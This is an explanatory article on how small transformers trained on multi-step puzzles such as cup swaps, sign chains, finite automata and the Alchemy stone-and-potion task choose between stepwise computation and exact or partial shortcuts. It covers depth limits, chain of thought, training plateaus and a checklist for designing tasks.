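# Stepwise and Shortcut Strategies in Transformers Trained on Multi-Step Tasks

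## What stepwise and shortcut strategies are

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can solve a task with several dependent steps in more than one way. It can use a stepwise strategy, carrying out the steps in order and using each result in the next, or a shortcut, which is some other rule that gives the right answer, always or fairly often, with less computation. Most of what researchers know about the difference comes from small models and artificial puzzles, where the designer can list plausible methods in advance and check which one a model uses. The method matters because two models with the same test score can perform differently when the inputs change, for instance when sequences are longer than any in training.

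### One puzzle, three methods

Three cups in a row cover a red, a green and a blue ball, in that order from left to right (R G B). Someone makes four swaps: left with middle, middle with right, left with right, and left with middle. What order are the balls in at the end?

The obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time. R G B becomes G R B, then G B R, then R B G, then B R G. That takes four steps, and each must wait for the previous one to finish.

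The swaps can also be combined in pairs, without tracking the balls. Swapping left with middle and then middle with right sends whatever is on the left to the right end and moves the other two one place to the left. Swapping left with right and then left with middle has the same effect. Applying this shift twice turns R G B into G B R, then B R G. Two people could work out the two pairs at the same time and then merge their results, which takes two rounds instead of four. The saving grows with the number of swaps, and 100 swaps need only seven rounds of pairing.

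A simpler method is to count the swaps without tracking which cups moved. Three balls have six possible orders, and an even number of swaps can reach only three of them: R G B, G B R and B R G. Four swaps is an even number, so the answer is one of those three. Guessing among them is right one time in three instead of one time in six, but counting alone cannot improve on that.

The puzzle is a multi-step task, one whose answer depends on an intermediate result that the solver has to work out first. The stepwise strategy is to follow the swaps one by one, computing each intermediate result and using it to compute the next. Pairing the swaps is an exact shortcut, a different computation that gives the right answer wherever it applies but needs fewer serial steps or fewer inputs. Counting the swaps is a partial shortcut, a rule that leaves out part of the task and so beats blind guessing but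 cannot reach full accuracy. Each swap is one hop, which means one application of a rule or one move along a link in a chain.

Whether a shortcut is exact or partial depends on the task. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, point out that with two cups the puzzle reduces to parity, or whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Counting swaps is therefore an exact shortcut for two cups. It doesn't help with three cups and one ball, because an even number of swaps can leave the cups in three different orders, each with the ball in a different place.

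Transformers learn methods like these. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models showed the signs of pairing. Others computed the parity first and then used a form of pairing for the rest. The study did not find the swap-by-swap method in any of the models.

Research papers use the word "shortcut" for all of these things and a few more, so a report that a model "took a shortcut" can mean several different things. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), a news article about that permutation study, uses it for pairing, which is exact. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) also uses it for an exact solution, one whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps it replaces.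 The paper contrasts this with the more common use in deep learning, where a shortcut is a misleading statistical pattern. Liu and Lee's "visual shortcuts" include transparent cups that show the ball. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shortcut is a formula with fewer inputs. In one of the paper's number sequences, each term is the sum of the previous three, as in 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20. From the fifth term on, doubling the previous term and subtracting the term four places before the new one gives the same result, so the sixth term is 2 × 11 − 2 = 20. This formula needs two earlier terms instead of three, but it can't produce the fourth term.

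### Why one pass allows only so many steps

A transformer takes its input as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in a puzzle, symbols such as "swap left and middle". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted mix of the information at its own and earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

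A transformer layer computes all positions at once, so it can merge fifty pairs of swaps in parallel. But a layer can only use results from the layers below it, which limits sequential work. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that if each new state depends on the previous one, it has to be computed in a higher layer, until no layers are left. A 12-layer model that handles one swap per layer can therefore handle only 12 swaps. A model can get further on some sequences of updates because they reduce to a simpler function that one layer can compute. "Looped" transformers add depth by running the same layers several times, but each update still uses some of that depth, so the limit remains.

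In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one token and the next. At maximum input length, the bound is 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. An elementary operation is much smaller than a swap, so these figures can't be read as a number of hops. More importantly, the bound barely grows with input length. Doubling the length adds only eight operations to the smallest model's bound.

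A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next forward pass, which starts again at the first layer. A latent step happens inside the network during one forward pass and is not written out. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that depth caps the number of serial steps a model can perform when it answers directly, and that each step it writes raises the cap.

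The experiments also separate two possible benefits of written steps, extra information and extra serial computation. One group of models trained only on questions and final answers. A second trained on the full chain of thought and could read its earlier steps back. A third had to predict the intermediate results but never received them as input, so it got the extra information without the extra serial computation. On rearrangements of five objects, only the second group did well. Accuracy in the other two mostly stayed near 20%, the score expected from guessing a number from one to five.

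Those models were shallow, however. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 100-move sequences, including permutations of five objects, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy without any written steps. So a model can answer a long sequence correctly and directly even when it has too few layers to track one step per layer.

### Loss, accuracy and chance

Most of the models in this field learn by next-token training. The model sees the start of a sequence and assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Cross-entropy loss measures how far it has to go. For a single prediction it is

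$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct token}),$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on the right token and grows as that probability shrinks. Accuracy is cruder: the share of cases in which the model's most probable token is the right one. Loss can fall for a long time while accuracy stands still, because a right answer held with 90% confidence counts the same as one held with 40%.

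For the three-ball puzzle, with natural logarithms and probability spread evenly over the orders that remain, the figures come out like this:

| Method | Probability on the right order | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 1/6 | 1.79 | 17% |
| Counting swaps | 1/3 | 1.10 | 33% |
| Pairing swaps | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Swap by swap | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of blind guessing (17% here). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 80% on the shell-game clips in the Perception Test, a video benchmark. When Liu and Lee re-examined those clips, the model scored 31% on the ones with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing gives 33%.

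A score above chance also needs careful interpretation, because a model can use a partial shortcut to narrow the possible answers and then guess among them. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) used a puzzle in which potions turn stones into other stones. There are 108 possible stones, but only eight occur in any one round. Their model soon learned to answer with one of the eight. Picking randomly among those eight requires no understanding of what any potion does, yet it gives the right answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% for picking randomly among all 108.

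Such progress often comes with a plateau, a stretch of training when accuracy or loss barely changes before a sudden improvement. In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) saw the loss on multi-step tasks stall for hundreds of passes through the data, then drop abruptly when the model learned the intermediate step. Some researchers try to get past plateaus with a curriculum, training the model on easier or shorter instances before harder or longer ones.

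### Why equal scores cannot separate two methods

The last two rows of the table are identical, and more test questions of the same kind would not change that. Even a large test cannot distinguish two methods that give the same output on all of its inputs.

The usual safeguard is to test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. This guards against memorisation if the split is strict. For rules that use the two previous numbers, Chen and colleagues made sure that no pair of neighbouring numbers in a test sequence occurred in any training sequence, since a model could otherwise recall what followed the pair. But a held-out test cannot distinguish between two methods that both give correct answers.

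An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data, such as longer sequences or a different mix of symbols. This can expose a shortcut that is correct in principle but that the model has only partly learned. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Accuracy was near perfect on ordinary test data but fell as the proportion of ones moved away from one half, the proportion used in training. This is probably because the models counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was odd or even, and the lookup failed for counts that were rare in training. A model that switched between "odd" and "even" each time it read a one would not have had this problem.

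In other cases, telling the two strategies apart requires an input that breaks the rules of the task. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic with one written intermediate step, using numbers that wrap around from 96 to 0. A typical line runs 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The model could get 96 from the written step, or it could compute a skip-step answer, which comes directly from the question and ignores the written step. On every correct line both routes give the same number, so both bring the loss to zero. But if the 18 is changed to 30 by hand, the written step leads to 11 while the question still leads to 96.

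The two strategies can't be told apart this way in the cups task, because pairing and swap-by-swap tracking, when carried out correctly, give the same answer for every possible list of swaps. To tell which one a model uses, a researcher has to study its mistakes or examine its internal computations.

### Four orders of learning

Some models learn the easy rule first and the full procedure later, but this is only one of four orders found in the evidence. Three of the four come from the number sequences of Chen and colleagues. In that setting, the original rule, which builds each term from the ones just before it, serves as the stepwise strategy. The point in a sequence at which the shortcut first becomes usable varies.

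- A model can learn the shortcut and later the stepwise strategy. This happened when the shortcut became usable after a moderate number of terms.
- It can go straight to the stepwise strategy, with no shortcut phase at all, as it did when the shortcut became usable only late in the sequence.
- It can keep the shortcut for good. When the shortcut was available almost from the start, models learned it readily and struggled to learn the original rule.
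- It can start stepwise and drift into skip-step answers. Wang and colleagues saw this when they corrupted about one written step in ten but only one question in a hundred, which made the question the more reliable guide to the answer.

The permutation models are among those that never stop using a shortcut, although some switch from a partial shortcut to an exact one during training. These models get the parity right early and the full order only later, without ever following the swaps one by one.

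## Choosing a task whose shortcuts are known

A score of 33% on the three-cup puzzle is easy to interpret, because counting swaps gives exactly that score. On a task that nobody has analysed in this way, any score is hard to interpret, even 100%. Artificial tasks are useful because a designer can list their shortcuts before training any model. A designer who misses a shortcut can mistake a model's use of it for multi-step reasoning, as nearly happened in 2026 with a set of 80-hop questions.

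### Counting minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced a task whose name stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each input is a shuffled list of short equations, or clauses. One clause sets a variable to +1, and each of the others defines a variable as plus or minus another. The model must give the value of every variable. For example:

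a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e

The stepwise strategy starts from a, the only variable with a known value, and looks for the clause that uses it. That clause gives b = −1. Repeating the step gives e = −1, f = −1, d = +1 and finally c = +1, with each value depending on the one before.

Finding c on its own takes much less work. We know c is the last variable in the chain because it is the only letter that appears once. Its value is $(-1)^m$, where $m$ is the number of minus signs in the whole list. Here $m = 2$, so c = +1. This shortcut is exact, but it works only for the last variable. The value of f depends on the minus signs that come before it in the chain, and the shuffled list doesn't show which those are. Still, a model that has c can work backwards to d and f, and so solve the chain from both ends.

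Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT models on chains of twelve variables. BERT has twelve layers with separate weights, while ALBERT applies the same layer twelve times, which suits a procedure that repeats one step. In both, accuracy on the last variable improved earlier than on almost all the others. The researchers suggest that the models were "perhaps" counting minus signs, but they infer this from the order of learning rather than from a count found inside the network.

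The shortcut seemed to do harm. In a second experiment, some models trained on the answers for the first five variables, and others trained on those five plus the twelfth. The models given the extra answer did worse on variables that had no training answers, BERT on the sixth and ALBERT on the seventh.

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) found a similar split on shorter chains. After training on four clauses, both networks got the fourth variable right, but BERT was close to chance on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT did better. In small versions of the networks, each clause in ALBERT attended mostly to the clause before it, as a loop would require, while BERT's later layers attended mostly to one token in the first clause. BERT's attention pattern is not enough to identify which shortcut it uses,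 and Redman and colleagues say only further tests could confirm ALBERT's loop.

A designer can break sign counting by changing the shape of the chain. The list a = +1; b = −a; c = −a has two minus signs, so counting them would give c = +1, but b and c are both −1. A more thorough remedy is to use operations whose order matters. Sign flips give the same result in any order, so a model needs only their count. With three balls, swapping left with middle and then middle with right turns R G B into G B R, but the same two swaps in the opposite order give B R G. The counts are identical and the answers differ, so counting cannot solve the task. When Zhang and colleagues tried a three-object version of LEGO, models that started from random weights had trouble fitting even the training examples.

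### Listing the partial shortcuts

When the order of moves matters, counting them no longer gives the exact answer, but it can still narrow the possibilities, as the parity of the swaps does in the cups puzzle. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, give a general way to calculate by how much. Suppose a model uses only how often each move occurred, not the order. It can rule out some final states but can't distinguish between the rest, which form a class. For reversible moves, all the classes have the same size, $f$, so a model that picks at random within the right class is correct $1/f$ of the time.

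Could a cleverer guess do better? Only slightly, and only on short sequences. If each move is a uniformly random choice from all the possible rearrangements, the best accuracy available without order after $t$ moves is never less than $1/f$, and it exceeds $1/f$ by at most

$$\frac{f-1}{f}\cdot 2^{-(t+1)/2}\,\sqrt{t+3}.$$

After 17 moves, this excess is below 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the figures for several sets of moves. A rearrangement is "even" if an even number of swaps can produce it.

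| Moves | States | Blind guessing | Best without order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of an eight-position dial | 8 | 12.5% | 100% |
| All rearrangements of three objects | 6 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | 12 | 8.3% | 25% |
| All rearrangements of four objects | 24 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 120 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

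Trained transformers come close to these numbers. On even rearrangements of four objects, one of Zhang and Li's four-layer models predicted the right class 99.96% of the time and the right state 24.98% of the time. On all rearrangements of four objects, a model trained for five million updates still predicted little more than parity correctly after the first nine moves of a sequence.

The last row is attractive to a designer because a model gains nothing there by ignoring order. But some partial shortcuts use part of the order. The 24 arrangements of four objects also fall into six classes of four, and a model must track order to know which class an arrangement is in. One of Zhang and Li's transformers learned the six classes but identified the right arrangement within a class only about 25% of the time, which is chance.

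To catch such cases, a designer can look for every way of sorting the states into classes so that the classes of a sequence's first and second halves together determine the class of the whole. The permutations of four objects allow two such sortings besides the trivial ones, and the even permutations of five objects allow none. Zhang and Li surveyed standard transformers and found only classes of this kind. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, also passed through other classes, so a list that is complete for one architecture may be incomplete for another.

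### Exact shortcuts and the number of layers

A partial shortcut throws information away. Exact shortcuts keep all of it and save on serial steps, and Liu and colleagues worked out how much they can save. Their theory covers any finite automaton, meaning a system with a fixed, finite set of states and a rule for moving between them:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the symbol the system reads at that step. The cups puzzle fits this description. So does LEGO, which *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) treats as a case of tracking a state along a chain.

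A walker moves along a corridor with three cells. The symbol R moves it one cell right and L moves it one cell left, but it stays put if a wall blocks the move. If the walker starts in cell 1 and the sequence is R R L R, the stepwise strategy gives cells 2, 3, 2 and 3.

The alternative is to treat each symbol as a function, a table that lists where each starting cell leads. R sends cells 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 3, and L sends them to 1, 1, 2. The first pair, R R, sends them to 3, 3, 3, and the second pair, L R, sends them to 2, 2, 3. Applying the second pair's table after the first pair's gives 3, 3, 3. Computing the second pair's table does not require knowing where the walker was after the first pair.

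This works because composing functions is associative: $(h \circ g) \circ f = h \circ (g \circ f)$. The order of the symbols still matters, but the brackets can go anywhere. In a transformer, each position can begin with the table for its own symbol. One round of combining with a neighbour produces tables that cover two symbols, the next round four, then eight. As with the pairing of swaps, a sequence of $T$ steps needs about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so 1,000 steps take about 10. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for every finite automaton, so every task of this type has at least one exact shortcut. The width needed depends on the number of states, not on the length of the sequence.

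Some automata need even fewer layers, and parity needs only one. Attention averages the symbols so far, which amounts to counting the ones, and the small network after it converts the count into "odd" or "even".

A constant number of layers can be enough even when order matters. One example is a pointer on a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2, which starts at 0 and moves forward. "Advance" moves the pointer one place in its current direction, and "reverse" flips the direction. Suppose the sequence is advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance. A model can first find the direction at every step, which depends only on whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even. The four advances then count as +1, +1, −1 and +1. Their sum is 2, so the pointer ends at position 2. These two counts replace six steps that each depend on the one before, and the same method works for a sequence of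 six hundred steps.

The general version of this trick comes from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which splits any finite automaton into simple components in a fixed order. Each component reads the input and the states of the components before it. If the only components are counters that wrap around and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite, mathematicians call the automaton solvable. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can then simulate it with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the sequence's length. The dial is solvable. Its six configurations combine in the same way as the six rearrangements of three objects, which *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) uses as its example of a solvable group. Changing LEGO from sign flips to rearrangements of three objects therefore rules out simple counting, but a transformer could still use the shortcut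 that Liu and colleagues describe.

Rearrangements of five objects are different, because the even ones don't split into smaller parts. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate automata that contain them on ever longer sequences, unless two circuit classes that complexity theorists believe are different turn out to be the same. An automaton that tracks one ball under five cups is of this kind if the moves can produce every even rearrangement. Pairing still works, in about $\log_2 T$ rounds.

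*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the highest accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on different tasks. With all rearrangements of five objects, the circuit can find the parity but must guess the rest, so its accuracy is at most 1/60. With solvable groups, the limit is 100%. The paper's two control tasks, addition modulo 60 and a combination of even four-object rearrangements with a five-position counter, each have 60 states, as does the task using only even rearrangements of five objects. A designer can therefore compare tasks that have different shortcuts but the same number of possible answers.

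A constant number of layers can still be large. The general upper bound for solvable automata grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so it is already dozens of layers for six states. Pairing, by comparison, handles 100 steps in seven rounds. At the lengths most experiments use, the theory doesn't establish which shortcut needs fewer layers.

### What Liu and colleagues' models learned

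The 2022 experiments that accompanied this theory covered 19 automata. Models similar to GPT-2 had to report the state after each of 100 random symbols. The table shows the best accuracy on new sequences from 20 runs. Accuracy is averaged over all 100 positions, so even a weak model gets some credit for the easy first few.

| Automaton | Layers that suffice in theory | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
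|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with nine cells | Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | Constant | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Three-position dial with reversals | Constant | 27.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Even rearrangements of four objects | Constant | 35.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
| All rearrangements of four objects | Constant | 17.6% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | Grows with length | 23.1% | 100% | 100% |
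| All rearrangements of five objects | Grows with length | 11.8% | 51.8% | 99.9% |

With so few layers, the good models must have used some kind of shortcut. In theory, two layers can solve a corridor of any size by finding the last time the walker was at a wall and adding up the moves since. The trained corridor models had attention heads that picked out exactly those moments, which hints that they used this shortcut.

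The theory predicts the rest of the table poorly. The even rearrangements of five objects should be harder than those of four, yet the best models mastered the five-object task with seven layers and needed ten to pass 99% on the four-object task. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because each example gives the model more information when there are 60 possible answers than when there are 12.

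The choice of moves may matter too. Their five-object task used only three different moves, while Zhang and Li drew from all 60. Zhang and Li's four-layer models did no better than chance after the early positions.

Training was also unreliable. With 12 layers, the best parity run reached 100% but the median run only 86.4%. On three parity bits at once, which is no harder in theory, the best 16-layer run reached 80.6%, even though five layers had been enough for 100%.

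The shortcuts then failed on unfamiliar inputs. Transformers trained on sequences of 40 symbols lost accuracy when the share of ones changed, and they did much worse on longer sequences, which Liu and colleagues tested up to 128 symbols. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate. Varying the position labels during training helped the transformers, but they still did worse than the recurrent network.

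Writing each state into the sequence as the model went along, combined with biasing attention towards recent tokens, closed the gap. Writing the states down did not help with longer sequences by itself, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model can still use the parallel shortcut without using them.

### The 80-hop questions

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) studies looped transformers using an invented network of facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "Ann, neighbour, employer, mother", and the model has to name the entity at the end without being given the ones in between.

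On an early version of the dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops also did well on 80. This apparent depth of reasoning was suspicious because one of the successful models had trained with only four passes through its block of layers.

Kohli and colleagues used activation patching to study how a model answered a 60-hop question. They also ran the model on a second, random question, then copied internal activations from that run into the first run, one location at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. The large effects clustered around the last few relations, so the model was mostly using the end of the question and not the other hops.

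The three-cell corridor has the same weakness. After R R the walker is in cell 3 wherever it began, so a model can ignore everything before those two symbols. A relation that maps several entities to the same one also loses information about the start, and the losses add up along a chain.

Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by making every relation a permutation of the 200 entities. Each relation then links every entity to exactly one destination, and no two entities share a destination within a relation. A model that uses only the last few relations therefore can't rule out any of the 200 answers, and would be right about once in 200 tries.

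Performance on 80-hop chains disappeared. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops, and reached 24 with extra passes at test time. Permutations don't block every shortcut, though. They compose like other functions, so a model could in principle still combine the relations in pairs.

### Can theory predict what a model will learn?

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked whether the kind of theory used so far to list candidates also predicts the outcome of training. They compared seven theories of what transformers can compute with the performance of trained models on 19 tasks. One of the seven is closely related to Liu and colleagues' theory, which wasn't included. It defines "easy" tasks as those that constant-depth circuits can compute if their gates can count. The limit on five-object rearrangements involves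 the same class of circuits.

That theory rates 17 of the 19 tasks as easy and the other two as hard. Small transformers solved only eight of the 17 rated easy at the largest size tested, and they failed on both of the tasks rated hard. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. For example, six of the seven theories apply to chained lookups with few hops, and five of those six rate two and three hops as easy. The trained models managed two hops only on the shortest inputs and never managed three.

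Transformers have had mixed results on parity. One layer can compute it in theory, and Liu and colleagues' best models did so for 100 symbols, but Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer models failed with eight symbols. In the runs with the most data, accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% even on the training examples, which suggests that training failed rather than that the network can't represent parity.

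The training signal may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' models had to give a running answer after every symbol, and the first few answers are very easy. A model that gives only one answer for the whole sequence has no easy early answers to learn from. Altabaa and colleagues saw something similar with models that had to tell whether a graph contained a particular link. The models failed when trained on one answer per graph but could learn the task when they got feedback on every link.

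A designer can therefore use this kind of theory to work out which shortcuts exist and which ones a shallow model can't use, but not to predict which of the available ones a model will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists it as an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over working in sequence or in pairs.

### A checklist for task design

1. Reorder the operations. If the answer stays the same, a count can replace the chain. If it changes, work out how many answers a count still leaves open, and write down the accuracy that guessing among them would give.
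2. Look for classes of states that a model could track without knowing the exact state, including classes that depend on order.
3. Find out how well the last few symbols predict the answer on their own, and do the same for the first few. If they do much better than chance, replace operations that merge states with permutations.
4. Look for shortcuts peculiar to the task, such as shorter formulas in number sequences or symmetry in star-shaped graphs.
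5. Assume that pairing is available whenever the number of states is fixed and small. High accuracy with few layers is then no evidence of a stepwise strategy.
6. Add a control task with the same number of answers but different shortcuts.
7. Decide whether the model gets feedback on every step or only on the last, and keep this fixed when comparing tasks.
8. Hold back some test inputs on which the listed shortcuts give different answers from the stepwise strategy, such as chains with branches or repeated clauses. Add longer sequences and unusual counts, where a half-learned shortcut is likely to fail.

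## Reading accuracy during training

When a model's accuracy plateaus, the level of the plateau is a clue to what the model has learned. A puzzle with more parts than the three-cup one allows more kinds of partial knowledge, some of which produce the same accuracy. To distinguish these, Saha and colleagues split accuracy into factors, one for each thing the model has to get right.

### Stones and potions

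The stone-and-potion puzzle comes from a benchmark called Alchemy. A stone has a colour, a size and a roundness, each with three possible values, and a reward of −3, −1, +1 or +15, which gives the 108 possible stones (3 × 3 × 3 × 4). The eight stones in each round sit at the corners of an imaginary cube, and a potion moves a stone along an edge, turning it into the neighbouring stone. Potions come in three pairs, such as yellow and orange. Each pair acts along one axis of the cube, and the two potions in a pair undo each other. The eight stones and the effects of the potions vary between rounds, so the model has to work them out from examples in its input.

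The model is a transformer with four layers and about two million parameters. Saha and colleagues trained it separately on three tasks and tested it on rounds not in the training data.

- **Withheld pair:** the examples show what two pairs of potions do, and the question is about a potion from the remaining pair.
- **Composition:** the examples show every single-potion move, and the question applies two to five potions in a row.
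- **Decomposition:** the examples show only the results of two to five potions in a row, and the question is about one potion.

### Splitting the score into factors

In the withheld-pair task, the examples describe two opposite faces of the cube, with four stones each, but not how the faces connect. The withheld potion always moves a stone to the other face. A correct answer therefore has to be one of the round's eight stones (call this A), lie on the opposite face (B) and be exactly the right stone (C). Every answer that meets C also meets B, and every answer that meets B also meets A, so

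$$P[C] = P[A]\; P[B \mid A]\; P[C \mid A \cap B].$$

The bar means "given that". $P[B \mid A]$, the face factor, is the share of answers on the correct face among those that are one of the eight stones. $P[C \mid A \cap B]$, the stone factor, is the share of exactly right answers among those on the correct face. The equation holds whatever method a model uses, and it is useful because each kind of partial knowledge would give the factors different values.

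| What the model can do | $P[A]$ | Face factor | Stone factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick among the eight stones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Also find the right stone within a face | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Also choose the right face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The model learned these in the order the table lists them. $P[A]$ rose to 1 between about epochs 20 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The stone factor rose between about epochs 100 and 240, and the face factor between about 220 and 320.

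The model can find the right stone within a face before it knows which face to look at because the rewards follow the same layout in every round. A +15 stone, for example, has only +1 stones as neighbours. The model can use this layout to work out which stones are next to the one in the question without knowing what the withheld potion does.

Every stone has three neighbours, two on its own face and one on the opposite face. If the model picks one of the three at random, its answer is on the correct face only a third of the time, but an answer on the correct face is always the right stone. The accuracy is therefore 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 33%, which is higher than 12.5% even though the face factor has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Saha and colleagues observed such a dip in the face factor at about epochs 100 to 200, before it rose to 1.

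For a +15 or −3 stone, only the three neighbours have a suitable reward. For a +1 or −1 stone, the stone at the opposite corner of the cube has one too, which leaves four candidates. Early in training, answers with a suitable reward were right about a third of the time for +15 and −3 stones and about a quarter of the time for +1 and −1 stones, as expected from random picking among the candidates.

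A model can reach a stone factor of 1 just by knowing which stones are neighbours, so this value does not by itself show that the model has worked out most of what the potion does.

To test this explanation, Saha and colleagues hid the reward of the stone in the question while evaluating saved copies of the model from different points in training. The face factor was now ahead of the stone factor throughout, and the dip disappeared. Accuracy passed 40% but never reached 100%. When they hid every reward in the input, accuracy fell below 10%. So the order of stages depends partly on the clues in the test input, not only on what the model has learned.

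The curves also cover only runs that reached near-perfect accuracy. All 54 withheld-pair runs, which varied in training settings and starting weights, learned to pick among the eight stones and then to find the right stone within a face. Only about 7% went on to choose the right face within 1,000 epochs, while the rest got no further than a partial shortcut.

### Longer sequences of potions

In the composition task, the middle factor is whether the answer is a stone that the given number of potions could reach. Each potion moves the stone along one edge, and the sequences never revisit a stone. This leaves three possible stones after two or four potions and four after three or five, so choosing at random among them gives an accuracy of 33% or 25%, respectively.

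| Potions in the question | Picks among all eight | Picks among reachable stones | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 12.5% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 or 5 | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |

This is close to the swap-counting shortcut from the cups puzzle, because whether the number of potions is odd or even determines which stones are reachable. The model learned to pick among the eight stones by about epoch 30, then learned to pick among the reachable ones, and finally learned the exact answer. Saha and colleagues noticed no difference in timing between problems with two potions and problems with five.

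The equal timing could mean that the model learned to apply one potion and then repeated the step, but the cube also allows an easier, exact shortcut. The order of moves along different directions doesn't affect the final corner, so the model only needs to know whether the question uses each pair of potions an odd or even number of times. A four-layer model that handled one potion per layer would also have too few layers for five potions. Saha and colleagues suggest that the cube's shape explains the equal timing, but they did not trace the computation inside the network, and the accuracy curves are compatible with either method.

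Decomposition was slower, and the delay grew with the length of the example sequences. Here the middle factor is how often the model's answer is one of the four stones that the potion in the question can produce. It stayed near 0.5 for many epochs, which held accuracy at 12.5%. Once it rose, exact-answer accuracy soon rose too. Every run with two-potion examples finished, compared with about 13% of runs with five-potion examples. Longer sequences also lengthened the input from 581 tokens to 3,605, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the delay.

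In some of the failed five-potion runs, the models learned in a different order. Their wrong answers all had a plausible reward, but the models could not identify the correct stone among the plausible ones. A list of stages based on successful runs would misdescribe these runs.

### What changes while the score stands still

Training can still be changing a model in important ways while its accuracy curve is flat. Saha and colleagues froze one layer at a time, so that its weights stopped changing while the rest of the model kept training. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the model had learned to pick among the eight stones greatly delayed the later stages, and sometimes the model never reached them. Later freezes caused shorter delays. The layers were evidently still changing in ways that the later stages depended on.

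Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such changes directly. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at that position and the one before it. For example, an input that starts 5, 9, 14 has an output that starts 5, 14, 6.

The model soon learned the first output, which only requires copying, and its accuracy then plateaued. A model that always copies the first number correctly and guesses the rest would score about 12%, almost the same as one that guesses at random among eight Alchemy stones.

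Other tasks had their own partial solutions:

| Task | What the model gets right during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a sequence | The first number |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | The leading digit of the sum, which is 0 or 1 |
| Rearranging a sequence in a given order | The right elements, in the wrong order |

The models also often repeated the same output. In the neighbouring-sums task, the share of outputs equal to the next output rose to about 80% within the first 50 training steps. The network's internal vectors at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

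Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the model's attention that went to the inputs each output depends on. Between steps 50 and 150, this share grew noticeably while the loss hardly changed.

They then multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start of training, which shortened the plateau. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. When they started with the trained attention layer and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) and retrained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the trained embeddings alone, or with the trained network that follows attention, did not remove it. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the slow part of this task, though it doesn't explain why.

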